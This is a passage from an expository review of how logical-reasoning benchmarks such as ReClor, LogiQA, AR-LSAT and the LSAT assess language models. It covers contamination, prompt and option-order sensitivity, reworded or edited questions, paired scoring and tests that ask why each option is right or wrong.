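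Newer models also score about the same on ReClor's EASY and HARD questions. RoBERTa-large scored 35 points higher on EASY, the questions that encoders could often answer from the options alone. DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.1% on EASY and 95.9% on HARD, but it made only about 40 mistakes, so the gap would have been just 7 points even if all of them had been on HARD. GPT-4o's result is better evidence because it made about 100 mistakes, enough for a gap of 18 points, yet it scored 89.5% on EASY and 90.3% on HARD. The cues that helped encoders evidently contribute little to GPT-4o's score.

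Methods that add logic from outside the model now improve scores less than they used to. Cheng and colleagues' system, originally built to settle disputes between taxi-app drivers and passengers, gives a model written instructions drawn from past cases. On ReClor, it raised QwQ-32B's score from 92.2% to 93.7%. Faulty answer keys may now account for some of the remaining mistakes.

Individual scores still depend heavily on who runs the test. Cheng and colleagues report that QwQ-32B scored 83.9% on AR-LSAT without their system, while *GLoRE* reports 92.35%. Both teams used a test set of 230 questions, so the same model's results differ by about 19 answers on what should be the same test. Different prompts, limits on the length of the reasoning trace, or ways of extracting the final answer could explain the difference. A gap of a few points between two reasoning models from different papers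 is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

### Why contamination threatens published examinations

Suppose a model remembers the answers to half of a benchmark's questions and can work out 60% of the others. It will score 80%, the same as a model that worked out 80% of all the questions by reasoning.

Questions from published examinations are especially likely to end up in a model's training data. A developer can exclude the benchmark's files, but the same questions also appear in preparation books and on forums. A filter that searches for a question's exact wording will miss a tutor's paraphrase of it, and the tutor's explanation may be more useful to a model than the answer alone.

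Newer or less accessible questions may also have leaked into training data. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025) tested models on recent, paywalled practice papers for financial analysts. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on the first level, but the researchers could not rule out that people had reconstructed or discussed the questions online.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tried to measure contamination in MMLU, a benchmark of mostly college subjects. A search for matching text found that 13.8% of 513 sampled questions were contaminated. The researchers estimated that this raised the models' scores by 3 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the subject. They also reworded 100 questions to refer to things indirectly, and accuracy fell by 7 points on average and by nearly 20 points in law. Rewording can make a question harder as well as less familiar, so memory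 may not explain the whole drop.

These figures suggest that contamination accounts for some of a model's score, but not most of it. But MMLU is a different test, and the contamination rate for old law school questions could be much higher. The most direct check is to give models an examination written after they were trained.

### Civil service questions from 2022

In 2023, Liu and colleagues prepared 1,354 questions from the 2022 Chinese civil service examinations in the same format as LogiQA 2.0. They and the *GLoRE* team have tested several models on both sets.

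| Test-taker | LogiQA 2.0 | 2022 questions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 83% | −3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 48.8% | 33.2% | −15.5 |
| ChatGPT | 52.4% | 38.4% | −13.9 |
| GPT-4 | 72.3% | 58.5% | −13.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.2% | 71.6% | −4.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 86.3% | +0.6 |

GPT-4's drop of nearly 14 points on the 2022 questions is too large to be chance, and is what one would expect if GPT-4 had memorised some of the older answers. In *GLoRE*, Liu and colleagues instead take the lower score as a sign that GPT-4 had seen little of the newer material, which they say reduces concern about leaked answers. That is true for the 2022 questions, but the drop increases concern about the older ones.

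Memorising the English test questions can't explain RoBERTa's drop, which was even larger than GPT-4's, because RoBERTa was released in 2019 and the questions were translated in late 2021. RoBERTa was trained on LogiQA 2.0's own training questions, so it may have learned patterns in those examiners' questions that helped less on the 2022 ones. That wouldn't explain GPT-4's drop unless its training data included the benchmark from the web. Alternatively, the 2022 questions or their translations may have been harder for every model of that time.

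People scored only slightly lower on the new questions (83%) than on the original LogiQA (86%), but the comparison is weak because different small groups took each test. Five of the researchers answered 150 of the new questions, and three postgraduates took the original LogiQA.

QwQ-32B did equally well on both sets. It may have improved enough to handle unfamiliar questions, or its training text may have included both sets. The researchers had put the 2022 questions online in 2023, and *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) lists the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends, as November 2024.

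### A law school test from after the cutoffs

Ku used a newer examination, the April 2025 LSAT, which has 50 logical reasoning questions and 27 reading comprehension questions. LSAC releases one past LSAT each year, and this was the latest. Ku gave it to eight reasoning models whose developers all state a training cutoff before that date. For comparison, Ku also gave them ten older practice tests, with 1,037 questions in total. The models received each question separately, with five options and a one-line request for the answer.

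| Model | April 2025 test | Older tests |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.7% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 98.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.2% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 55.8% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 53.2% | 63.2% |

Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered all 77 new questions correctly, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 each missed one. On the LSAT's scale, a test taker can miss one question and still get the maximum score of 180. GPT-4 scored 163 in 2023, and the median for students admitted to Harvard Law School is 174. Five of the six large models scored above 97% on the older tests.

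A perfect score on 77 questions is compatible with a true accuracy of about 95%. A model that gets 97.2% of such questions right in the long run, as Kimi K2 Thinking did on the older tests, will answer 77 in a row correctly about one time in nine. Kimi K2 Thinking missed one question when Ku shuffled the options and three under a different prompt, while DeepSeek-R1 got a perfect score under two other prompts. The large models apart from QwQ-32B are all about equally good at this test, and which of them got 77 out of 77 on a given run was a matter of chance.

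DeepSeek-R1 also answered 97.8% of the 633 older logical reasoning questions correctly. ReClor has the same kind of question, and Cheng and colleagues report a score of 96.0% on it for the model. *GLoRE* reports only 77.88% on ReClor, so there was probably a problem with its prompt or scoring.

### Changing the prompt and repeating the question

Ku then varied the conditions to see what the scores depended on. One prompt told the model to act as an LSAT instructor with a perfect score, identify the premises and conclusion, and eliminate each wrong option with a reason. Another told it to reply with only a letter. On the older tests, neither prompt made a significant difference to any model's overall accuracy. GPT-5, for example, scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% under the three prompts. The letter-only prompt may have done so little harm because a reasoning model can still write a thinking trace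 before it answers.

The order of the options made no significant difference either. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with the original order and 98.7% after shuffling, and only five of its 1,037 answers changed between right and wrong. A model that had memorized only the letters of the correct answers would have done much worse after shuffling. However, shuffling can't detect a model that has memorized the text of the correct options.

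The two small models also scored about the same after shuffling, but between 25% and 30% of their answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They must have been partly guessing on many of the questions.

In the third experiment, each model answered every question five times, and Ku scored the most common answer. This raised the large models' scores by less than two points. Ku concludes that their mistakes are consistent, with the same wrong answer usually appearing all five times. That fits the April 2025 test but not the older ones. GPT-5 got about 28 of the 1,037 older questions wrong on its first attempt, and the vote corrected 18 of them. Most of its mistakes there were slips on questions it could usually answer, rather than failures to follow the argument.

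### Switching the thinking off

Two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, let users turn off the thinking trace. Ku compared their accuracy on the older tests with and without it.

| Model | Questions | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Logical reasoning | 99.1% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5 | Reading comprehension | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Logical reasoning | 97.9% | 94.0% |
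| Claude Opus 4 | Reading comprehension | 97.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Opus 4 lost 3.9 points on logical reasoning and about 0.2 points, or one question, on reading comprehension. If the trace only gave the model more time to read carefully, it would probably help with both. GPT-5 lost 3.8 and 2.7 points, respectively, so the contrast is clear only for Claude Opus 4.

Near the top of the scale, a difference of a few points can represent a large share of the mistakes. GPT-5 got 30 of the 633 logical reasoning questions wrong with thinking off and six wrong with thinking on. On the April 2025 test, turning thinking off lowered GPT-5's logical reasoning score from 49 out of 50 to 46, and Claude Opus 4's from 49 to 44.

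The true benefit of thinking may be somewhat smaller. GPT-5 scored 95.5% on the older tests without thinking. With thinking on, it scored 98.8% in the run Ku used for this comparison, but 97.3% on the first of its five repeated attempts, so the benefit could be from about 1.8 to 3.3 points.

With thinking off, both models still answered at least 94% of the older logical reasoning questions correctly, so most LSAT questions don't require a long thinking trace. The models may still have written out steps in their replies, because the basic prompt allowed explanations.

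This result differs from the one on AR-LSAT, where reasoning models did much better than GPT-4o, but the two tests contain different kinds of questions. AR-LSAT consists of logic games, which the LSAT dropped in August 2024. The April 2025 test therefore had none, and the older questions that Ku used were also all logical reasoning or reading comprehension. If implication questions are as rare on the LSAT as in ReClor, the April 2025 test had only two or three of them. A perfect score on the present LSAT is thus mostly evidence that a model can judge arguments.

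### Grading the thinking traces

The two small models show that a thinking trace does not guarantee good reasoning. DeepSeek trained them to imitate the traces of DeepSeek-R1, which is nearly a hundred times their size. They write in the same style but score below 64%.

One question presents an argument about early paper currency and playing cards. DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified the argument's assumption that the cards were made of paper. The 7B model's trace, though confidently worded, chose the claim that playing cards were not available in Massachusetts before 1690, which the argument does not need. Small size probably does not fully explain such failures, since Qwen3-8B, which is about as small, scored 87.3% on ReClor according to Cheng and colleagues.

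In a pilot study, Ku tried to improve the 7B model by selecting its better traces.

1. Ku took 209 questions from two other LSATs, for which official explanations say why each option is right or wrong.
2. Each of the model's traces received a mark out of ten. For each of the five options, it earned one point for the right verdict and another for the right reason.
3. A copy of the 7B model learned to predict these marks from the question and the trace.
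4. On the April 2025 test, the original model answered each question five times, and the copy chose the answer whose trace it rated highest.

Traces that led to right answers averaged 0.89 of the full mark, compared with 0.47 for those that led to wrong ones. So when the model chose correctly, its trace usually gave good reasons for rejecting the other options too. But the marks include a point for the verdict on the right option, which guarantees some of that difference.

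Using the grader to select answers raised the model's score from 40 to 49 out of 77. Taking the most common of the five answers gave 43. The grader got nine questions right that the vote got wrong, and got three wrong that the vote got right. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in seven, so the pilot is promising but not conclusive. The model's score also remained far below DeepSeek-R1's.

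### Old questions and new ones

If the models had relied on remembered answers, they should have done better on the older tests, which were available before their training cutoffs. For seven of the eight models, the two scores were within three points, and three of the six large models did slightly better on the new test. The exception was the Llama 8B model, which had a ten-point gap. That gap may be noise, because the model's score on the new test ranged from 53% to 70% depending on the prompt.

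This is good evidence that the scores do not come mainly from memorised answers. However, a score near 98% on 77 questions has a margin of error of about three points, so memorisation could still account for a point or two. The training cutoffs are also self-reported by the developers, and several of the models came out after April 2025, so newer text could have entered a later stage of their training. The evidence is safest for QwQ-32B, which Alibaba released in March 2025, before anyone sat the test. It scored 92.2% on the new questions and 93.2% on the old ones.

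The models may still have memorised many of the older questions. Equal scores on older and unseen questions show only that they didn't need to, because a model that can solve 98% of the older questions without remembering the answers gains almost nothing from memorising them.

The same reasoning applies to ReClor, because its questions are very similar to the logical reasoning questions in the April 2025 test. A model could plausibly score 96% on ReClor without contamination. The reasoning does not apply to AR-LSAT, whose logic games are all at least ten years old and have no official successors. The 2022 LogiQA questions were new to GPT-4 at best, and GPT-4 did much worse on them.

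## Experiments that change the form of a question but keep its logic

A conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows if someone reorders or rewords the premises. According to *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025), a method's soundness should not depend on how the problem is worded. Researchers therefore test models on the same question in more than one form.

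### Changes that keep the answer and changes that alter it

An answer-preserving change keeps a question's logic and correct answer the same. One example is replacing the football rule "if W is on, then X is on" with "if X is off, then W is off."

A minimal edit changes as little as possible but gives the question a different right answer. Suppose the rule becomes "if W is off, then X is on". V must still be on and X off, but now W must be on too, because leaving W off would require X to be on. The right option becomes "V and W both on", and the rules don't determine whether Y plays. This edit changes one word, while the answer-preserving change rearranges the whole sentence. A model that relied on how similar the passage's wording looked might therefore wrongly keep its answer after the one-word edit and wrongly change it after the rearrangement.

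Changes that preserve the correct answer can expose a model whose answers depend on wording or order, but they may not expose one that has memorised the answer, since that answer is still right. Minimal edits that change the correct answer can expose memorisation, because a model that repeats the old answer will be wrong.

In *RobustLR* (2022), Sanyal, Liao and Ren applied both kinds of change to problems made of facts and rules in English. Models fine-tuned on deductive datasets did not handle either kind reliably, and were most inconsistent on negation.

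For argument questions, it is harder to be sure that two versions are equivalent, because no program can check whether a paraphrase leaves an argument equally strong. A slight change of wording can matter a lot. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes an example from *CLOMO* (2023), a test in which models must make such edits themselves. The original argument is that government policies are "fully responsible" for a rise in gasoline prices, and the edit changes this to "partly leads". Evidence of a second cause would weaken the first version but hardly affect the second.

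### Shuffled options and replaced answers

In *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Bao, Gendron and colleagues (2023) made three altered versions of each of the reading benchmarks ReClor, LogiQA and LogiQA 2.0. They called the results ReClor-plus, LogiQA-plus and LogiQAv2-plus.

- **Shuffled.** The options appear in a random order.
- **Replaced.** "None of the other options is correct" takes the place of the right option, and the question ends with a note that the model can also say there is no correct answer.
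- **Both.** The replacement option can appear anywhere in the list.

These experiments change the answer options but not the passages. On ReClor's 500 validation questions, shuffling the options had little effect on accuracy, but replacing the correct option lowered it sharply for every model.

| Model | Original | Shuffled | Replaced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57.0% | 57.3% | 19.2% | 18.5% |
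| GPT-4 | 87.4% | 84.1% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| LReasoner | 73.2% | 71.0% | 23.2% | 34.2% |
| MERIt | 79.6% | 79.6% | 25.8% | 24.6% |
| AMR-LDA | 81.2% | 81.2% | 33.6% | 33.6% |

The last three are fine-tuned encoders with extra training on logical relations. As Bao and colleagues explain, shuffling should make no difference to a model that scores each option separately. The identical scores for MERIt and AMR-LDA therefore result from how encoders work and are not evidence of reasoning.

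GPT-4 does receive all the options at once, but its score fell by only three points, so it had not simply memorized the letters of the right answers. Ku's LSAT results for GPT-5 support the same conclusion.

On LogiQA 2.0, by contrast, shuffling the options cut GPT-4's score from 52.3% to 26.2% and GPT-3.5's from 50.9% to 27.0%, both close to chance. Bao and colleagues suggest that LogiQA 2.0 is the more reliable measure because neither model had seen it in training. But shuffling should lower scores most where a model has memorised the answer letters, so it should matter least on an unseen benchmark. GPT-4 also scored 52.8% on the shuffled version of the first LogiQA, and more than half of LogiQA 2.0 consists of new translations of the same questions. An error in preparing or scoring the shuffled LogiQA 2.0 questions therefore seems likelier than a complete loss of ability.

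### Why "none of the other options" is a harder answer

Bao and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen the original questions in training without learning to reason in general. That conclusion depends on the altered questions being about as hard as the originals, but there are several reasons to think they are harder.

On an original question, the model can compare the options and choose the most convincing one, even if two seem acceptable. Comparison no longer works on a replaced question, because the model has to reject all three distractors. A model that correctly rejects each distractor 80% of the time, independently, would reject all three only 51% of the time (0.8³).

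This can't fully explain GPT-4's result, however. To score 14.5% for this reason alone, it would have to reject each distractor only about 53% of the time. That is barely better than chance and hard to reconcile with its 87% on the original questions.

On many argument questions, the replacement may not be correct. Test takers have to choose the best option, and removing the best one makes another option the best. In the headlights question, the option about poor daytime visibility explains half of the puzzle, so a test taker who followed the directions could reasonably choose it once the right option was gone.

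The football question avoids this problem because each distractor breaks a rule. "None of the other options" is therefore strictly correct, and the reader reaches it by the same steps as before. This makes replacement a fairer test on deductive questions, but ReClor has few of them. LogiQA has more, and GPT-4's score fell there too, from 43.2% to 10.1%.

Models may also avoid the phrase "none of the others" itself. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) points out that this option is common in multiple-choice tests but usually wrong. The study replaced the correct answer with it in MMLU and in a set of unpublished Spanish university entrance questions. On the English version of MMLU, GPT-3.5 fell from 66% to 9%, far below chance, while the reasoning model o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%.

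Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret these drops in accuracy as a sign that models depend on memory. But the models lost an average of 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the unpublished questions. If memorised answers were the main cause, the loss on the unpublished questions should have been much smaller.

Accuracy on questions whose answer is "None of the above choices" depends heavily on whether the prompt includes an example with that answer. *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (2023) reports 40.9% accuracy with such an example and 13.7% without one, on a test built from ReClor passages.

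More recent models are less reluctant to choose a "none of these" option. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) added one to every question in a general reading test, then removed the right answer from some questions. On those questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong option 10% of the time, while the worst of the 11 models did so 56% of the time. But when the right answer was there, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose "none" on 18% of questions. Bao and colleagues' replaced sets could not reveal this error, because "none" is the right answer to every question in them.

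### Training on altered questions

The same feature affects the results of training a model on altered questions. Bao and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a small language model, on each benchmark separately. They compared training on ordinary questions alone with training on the same number of questions, half of which had both changes.

| Benchmark | Half altered in training? | Original questions | Questions with both changes |
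|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | No | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| ReClor | Yes | 15.4% | 16.4% |
| LogiQA | No | 11.1% | 22.7% |
| LogiQA | Yes | 4.3% | 65.6% |
| LogiQA 2.0 | No | 19.1% | 15.5% |
| LogiQA 2.0 | Yes | 35.4% | 79.2% |

Bao and colleagues conclude that altered questions help when the training set is large, as in LogiQA 2.0. On that dataset, the model improved from 19.1% to 35.4% on the original questions but stayed at 21% on questions with only the options shuffled. It also scored more than twice as high on the altered questions as on the originals, even though the altered ones should be at least as hard. The simplest explanation is that it learned to pick the phrase. The LogiQA results support this, because the model reached 65.6% on the altered questions while getting almost none of the originals right.

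A second method, adding logically equivalent sentences to the prompt, raised GPT-4's score from 13.1% to 87.7% on ReClor questions with both changes. This is slightly above its score on the original questions, which is surprising because the changed questions are harder. The program that restates the options may have been unable to usefully restate "none of the other options is correct", which would have made the right option stand out.

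### Paired scoring

Comparing average accuracy before and after a change can hide most of its effect. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions in two equivalent versions.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both versions | 80 | 60 |
| Right on the first version only | 0 | 20 |
| Right on the second version only | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong on both versions | 20 | 0 |
| Accuracy on each version | 80% | 80% |
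| Paired score | 80% | 60% |

Model A and Model B both score 80% on each version, but rewording changes whether Model B answers correctly on 40 questions. Its score stays the same because it gains as many correct answers as it loses. Paired scoring counts a question only if the model answers both versions correctly, which gives Model A 80% and Model B 60%.

Jiang and Zhai state that average accuracy equals the paired score plus half the share of questions on which the model answers exactly one version correctly. For Model B, that is 60 + 40/2 = 80. A model with 80% accuracy on each version could have a paired score anywhere from 60% to 80%.

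GPT-5-mini scored 70% on Jiang and Zhai's ordering puzzles and 72% after the wording was changed. Out of 1,800 pairs, 278 answers went from right to wrong and 314 went from wrong to right.

Some of these flips would have happened even with identical wording, because a language model's word choice is usually partly random. On lists of up to 256 names, GPT-5-mini gave the same answer to an identical prompt only 78.9% of the time, compared with 68.5% when the wording changed. About two-thirds of the changed answers would therefore probably have occurred anyway. A paired score is a fair measure of reliability, but measuring the effect of wording alone also requires asking the identical question twice.

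Paired scoring also gives less credit for lucky guesses. Random guessing gets both versions of a four-option question right one time in 16. Eltahir and colleagues describe a stricter method, CircularEval, which requires the right answer under every rotation of the four options and reduces that chance to one in 256.

### Symbolic edits to logic games

In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) instead changed the logic of questions in a way that left the answer the same. They applied this change to AR-LSAT exam questions, FOLIO and a set of artificial ordering puzzles.

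1. They start with a version of the problem in symbolic logic.
2. A program changes one logical operator, such as "greater than" to "less than" or "or" to "and".
3. A solver works out the new answer. If it is the same as before, the edit stays.
4. A language model revises the English sentence to match, for example by changing "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" to "to the left".
5. The program moves on to the next sentence and keeps the earlier edits.

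The passage looks nearly the same after the change, but the reader has to work through different rules to reach the same answer. The models were small open ones, with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

Average accuracy on AR-LSAT barely changed. Qwen3-4B, the better of the two models whose averages appear in the main results, scored 84.8% on the original 230 questions and 83.0%, 82.2% and 83.5% after one, two and three edits. This is partly because a question without a valid edit keeps its original result in the calculation. The reported percentages imply that only 98 of the 230 questions had one edit and 26 had three. Even if Qwen3-4B had failed all 26, its average would have fallen by at most about 11 points.

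Across the 98 edited questions, 18 of Qwen3-4B's answers flipped between right and wrong. Its total fell by four, so it must have lost 11 correct answers and gained seven. Gemma3-27B, which scored only 33%, had 21 flips. Thatikonda and colleagues treat this as evidence that models do not reliably follow the logical structure. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the study does not report how many answers flip when the unedited questions are simply asked again.

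They also made single edits that changed the correct answer. Only 22 AR-LSAT questions could be edited this way, so they left that benchmark out. On FOLIO, Gemma3-27B's accuracy fell by 23 points when the edit changed the answer but rose by nearly four points when it did not. When the edit changed the answer, the model still gave the original one 27.5% of the time, which could mean that it had memorized the question.

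However, ordinary mistakes could account for most of that. FOLIO has three possible answers, so one of the two wrong answers to an edited question is always the old one. If Gemma3-27B's accuracy on the original questions was close to its overall 81%, it would have been wrong on roughly 42% of the edited ones. Random errors would then have matched the old answer on about 21% of the edited questions, which is only slightly below the observed rate.

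Larger collections of answer-changing edits exist for the reading benchmarks. *Thought-Path Contrastive Learning via Premise-Oriented Data Augmentation for Logical Reading Comprehension* (2024) describes 5,075 altered versions of ReClor's training questions and 13,477 of LogiQA 2.0's. The researchers paired each altered question with its original to train models, rather than to test whether existing models would change their answers.

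### Obfuscated premises

Reasoning models have also done badly on some rewritten deductions. Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, took 272 problems from FOLIO, simplified the English, and then made the premises as convoluted as they could without changing what followed from them. GPT-5 scored 98% on the simplified problems but 56% on the convoluted ones, and o4-mini fell from 92% to 68%. Two undergraduates who tried the questions averaged up to 99%.

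In one problem, GPT-5 correctly concluded that a video game had sold more than a million copies. It then treated this as necessary for a place in the top ten, when the premises made it sufficient. The football question involves the same confusion between "only if" and "if".

Some of the rewritten sentences are not equivalent to the originals, though. "Humans are mammals" becomes a statement that it is false that, if there exists something that is not an animal, then there exists a human who is not a mammal. A conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The new sentence therefore means that every human is a mammal, as before, but also that something exists that is not an animal. Any conclusion that followed from the original still follows, so the answer stays the same, but the new sentence is harder to understand and few people would write it.

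Borah and colleagues' other 836 questions are puzzles about family relations, number series and directions, mostly from puzzle and test-preparation websites. They call the whole collection LogiQAte, but it is unrelated to LogiQA. Many of the rewritten puzzles take more work to solve, as well as being worded differently. A route of 5 km north and 3 km east becomes six movements that end in the same place. In one family puzzle, "A is the brother of B" becomes "A is the sister-in-law's husband of B", which could also describe the husband of B's wife's sister. Lower scores on these puzzles are therefore hard to attribute to sensitivity to form alone.

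Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, used a more controlled method. They generated deductions with a program and rewrote the rules using standard laws of logic. One law turns "if W is on, then X is on" into "either W is off or X is on". When they mixed three such laws, the accuracy of o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B fell by up to 20 points. Between 21% and 38% of the answers changed, about 20 points more than when they gave the models the original questions again. Explaining the laws in the prompt hardly helped.

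They argue that greater difficulty was not the main cause. Between two rewritten versions of the same questions, 12.5% of o3's answers went from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right, whereas added difficulty would mostly turn right answers into wrong ones. This is good evidence that o3 answered the two versions inconsistently, but it doesn't explain the fall of up to 20 points from the original questions. Losses there must have far outnumbered gains, so the rewritten rules were probably also harder for the models.

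### Reordering and rewording separately

Jiang and Zhai's competence-based evaluation separates the effect of the order of the statements from that of their wording. A program places between four and 1,024 people in a line and, for each neighbouring pair, writes a sentence giving who is in front of whom. The question is whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. Jiang and Zhai then reorder the statements, or reword them so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy".

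| Second version | GPT-4.1 accuracy | GPT-4.1 same answer | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 93.4% | 96.4% | 95.0% | 93.7% |
| Statements reordered | 93.2% | 92.6% | 93.6% | 91.1% |
| Half reworded | 90.3% | 89.9% | 84.8% | 85.5% |
| All reworded | 84.1% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 81.4% |

Reordering the statements lowered scores by at most 1.4 points. Rewording every statement lowered GPT-4.1's score by a further 9.1 points and GPT-5's by a further 11.2. One possible reason is that the original wording always names the person in front first. A model that relied partly on that pattern would make mistakes when "behind" reversed it. Jiang and Zhai also note that a model can answer from a single statement about someone at the end of the line, so a correct answer doesn't show that it worked through the whole chain.

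Changing the vocabulary made an even larger difference. When "in front of" and "behind" were replaced with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original form fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" to 78% of those questions, although "yes" was correct for only half.

Both models answered with little or no reasoning, since Jiang and Zhai ran GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting. On lists of up to 1,024 names, the newer GPT-5.4, with its reasoning effort set to high, scored 99.9% on the original wording and 99.4% on the reworded version. On lists of 2,048 names, it scored 94% and 65%, but the rewording method also changed at that length, so list length may not be the only cause of the drop.

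### From puzzles to examination passages

Bao and colleagues' experiments and Thatikonda and colleagues' AR-LSAT test use passages from the logical reading benchmarks. The other tests of deduction described here use generated problems, puzzle collections or FOLIO. Generated problems are useful because a program can guarantee the right answer and nobody has published them before. Results on them apply to examinations only to the extent that the tasks are similar.

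One important difference is that Jiang and Zhai's averages include lists with hundreds of names, whereas the football question has six players and the AR-LSAT committee game has seven directors. With eight people in the line, GPT-4.1 scored 100% on the original wording and 98.5% on the reworded version, and GPT-5 scored 99.5% and 95.5%. So on an ordering problem the size of an exam question, rewording had fairly little effect on these two models' scores, even without much reasoning.

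But logic games have more varied rules than a line of people. Jiang and Zhai ran a second test that is closer to them, using conditionals that put either the conditions first ("if a and b, then c") or the conclusion first ("c whenever a and b"). GPT-5 at minimal effort got both versions right 79.5% of the time with four rules and 58.5% with eight. The problems use invented words, so common sense can't help, and Jiang and Zhai give no figure for repeating the identical question. Still, the results suggest that wording could affect a model's answers on short passages with conditional rules if the model doesn't reason first.

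The puzzles are least relevant to ReClor's argument questions, because a model that can handle every equivalent form of a conditional may still misjudge which fact would best explain the headlights statistics. Sensitivity to wording is also not limited to logic questions. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two small models lost between 6 and 10 points on paraphrased questions from ARC, the school science test. A similar loss on paraphrased logical reading questions could come from trouble with the English rather than with the inference.

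## Experiments that ask why each option is right or wrong

A reader who reasons through a four-option question judges that one option is right and that each of the other three is wrong, but the answer is a single letter, which shows only which option the reader preferred. In the headlights question, one model might choose the option about careful drivers because it explains both facts in the passage, while another might choose it because it mentions drivers, headlights and the law, as the passage does. A high score over many questions shows that a model's method usually works, but doesn't show which method the model used.

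*Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2023) presents RULE, a test that asks why a given option in a ReClor question is right or wrong.

### From exam options to subquestions

Kawabata and Sugawara built RULE in four steps.

1. They gave crowdworkers 1,200 questions from ReClor's training set, with the right options marked. For each option, a worker wrote one sentence explaining why it was right or wrong.
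2. A different worker saw each reason on its own and tried to match it to its option. This removed reasons that were too vague and left 3,828 of the 4,800.
3. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI language model, turned each option into a subquestion asking why that option was right or wrong. The four reasons became the answer options for every subquestion on the same passage. If one of the four had failed the matching check, "None of the above choices" took its place.
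4. Three workers answered each subquestion. It stayed in the test if at least two were right, or if all three chose "None of the above choices", which then became the right answer.

This left 3,003 subquestions on 943 main questions. Of the subquestions, 785 ask why the right option is right and 2,218 ask why a wrong option is wrong.

In one passage, Trisha and Jerod disagree about the family. Trisha thinks families have become worse at raising children and giving adults stability, so people must return to traditional values. Jerod replies that families may be less stable than before, but most people don't mind, and what is good enough should be left alone. The main question is what they disagree about: whether the family is valued by most people, changing over time, adequate as it is, or no longer traditional. The right option is "adequate as it is".

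The worker's reason for accepting the answer is that Trisha thinks traditional families were better, while Jerod thinks families are good now. The reason for rejecting "no longer traditional" is that Trisha and Jerod agree about that, and the reason for rejecting "valued by most people" is that Trisha doesn't mention it. "None of the above choices" replaces the reason for rejecting "changing over time", presumably because that reason failed the matching check. The obvious reason for rejecting that option is that both speakers agree the family has changed, which a worker could easily have matched to "no longer traditional" instead.

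One subquestion asks for the source of the disagreement over whether the family is adequate. Another asks what evidence suggests that a disagreement over whether the family is no longer traditional "is not valid". Both have the same four answer options, so a model must identify which option of the main question each subquestion is about.

### Good reasons for accepting, poor reasons for rejecting

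The models did nearly as well as people at explaining right options and much worse at explaining wrong ones.

| Test-taker | Main questions | Why the right option is right | Why wrong options are wrong | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned on ReClor | 66.0% | 56.1% | 25.0% | 2.4% |
| Flan-UL2, no examples | 56.2% | 84.5% | 59.1% | 14.7% |
| InstructGPT, five ReClor examples | 71.8% | 88.4% | 57.1% | 18.2% |
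| LLaMA 2 70B, five ReClor examples | 80.3% | 90.0% | 49.4% | 17.7% |
| People | 91.5% | 93.0% | 78.9% | 52.9% |

The last column counts a main question only if the test-taker answered it and all its subquestions correctly. InstructGPT's 18.2% is the best model score in the table on this measure. LLaMA 2 70B reached 20.0% when given one ReClor example instead of five, and InstructGPT reached 23.1% when its five examples were subquestions.

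Flan-UL2 was the best of these models at explaining why options were wrong, although it did worst on the main questions. LLaMA 2 70B scored 24 points higher than Flan-UL2 on the main questions but 10 points lower on explaining the wrong options. Kawabata and Sugawara conclude that models can pick the right option without fully understanding why the others are wrong.

Questions about wrong options contain more negation, which might have confused the models. To check this, Kawabata and Sugawara removed the subquestions' wording and gave InstructGPT the passage, the main question, one option and the four reasons, then had it choose the reason that went with the option. It scored 89.7% on right options and 31.5% on wrong ones. The gap between right and wrong options grew, so negation in the subquestions can't be the main cause.

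They also tried adding the workers' reasons to the main questions. InstructGPT's accuracy was 72.2% without them and 91.4% with the reason for the right option. With only the reasons for rejecting the wrong options, it fell to 66.0%, even though a reader could have used those reasons to eliminate all three. InstructGPT may have chosen wrong options more often because the reasons mentioned them. For example, "Both agree that families are no longer traditional" repeats the wording of a wrong option.

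### How much RULE shows

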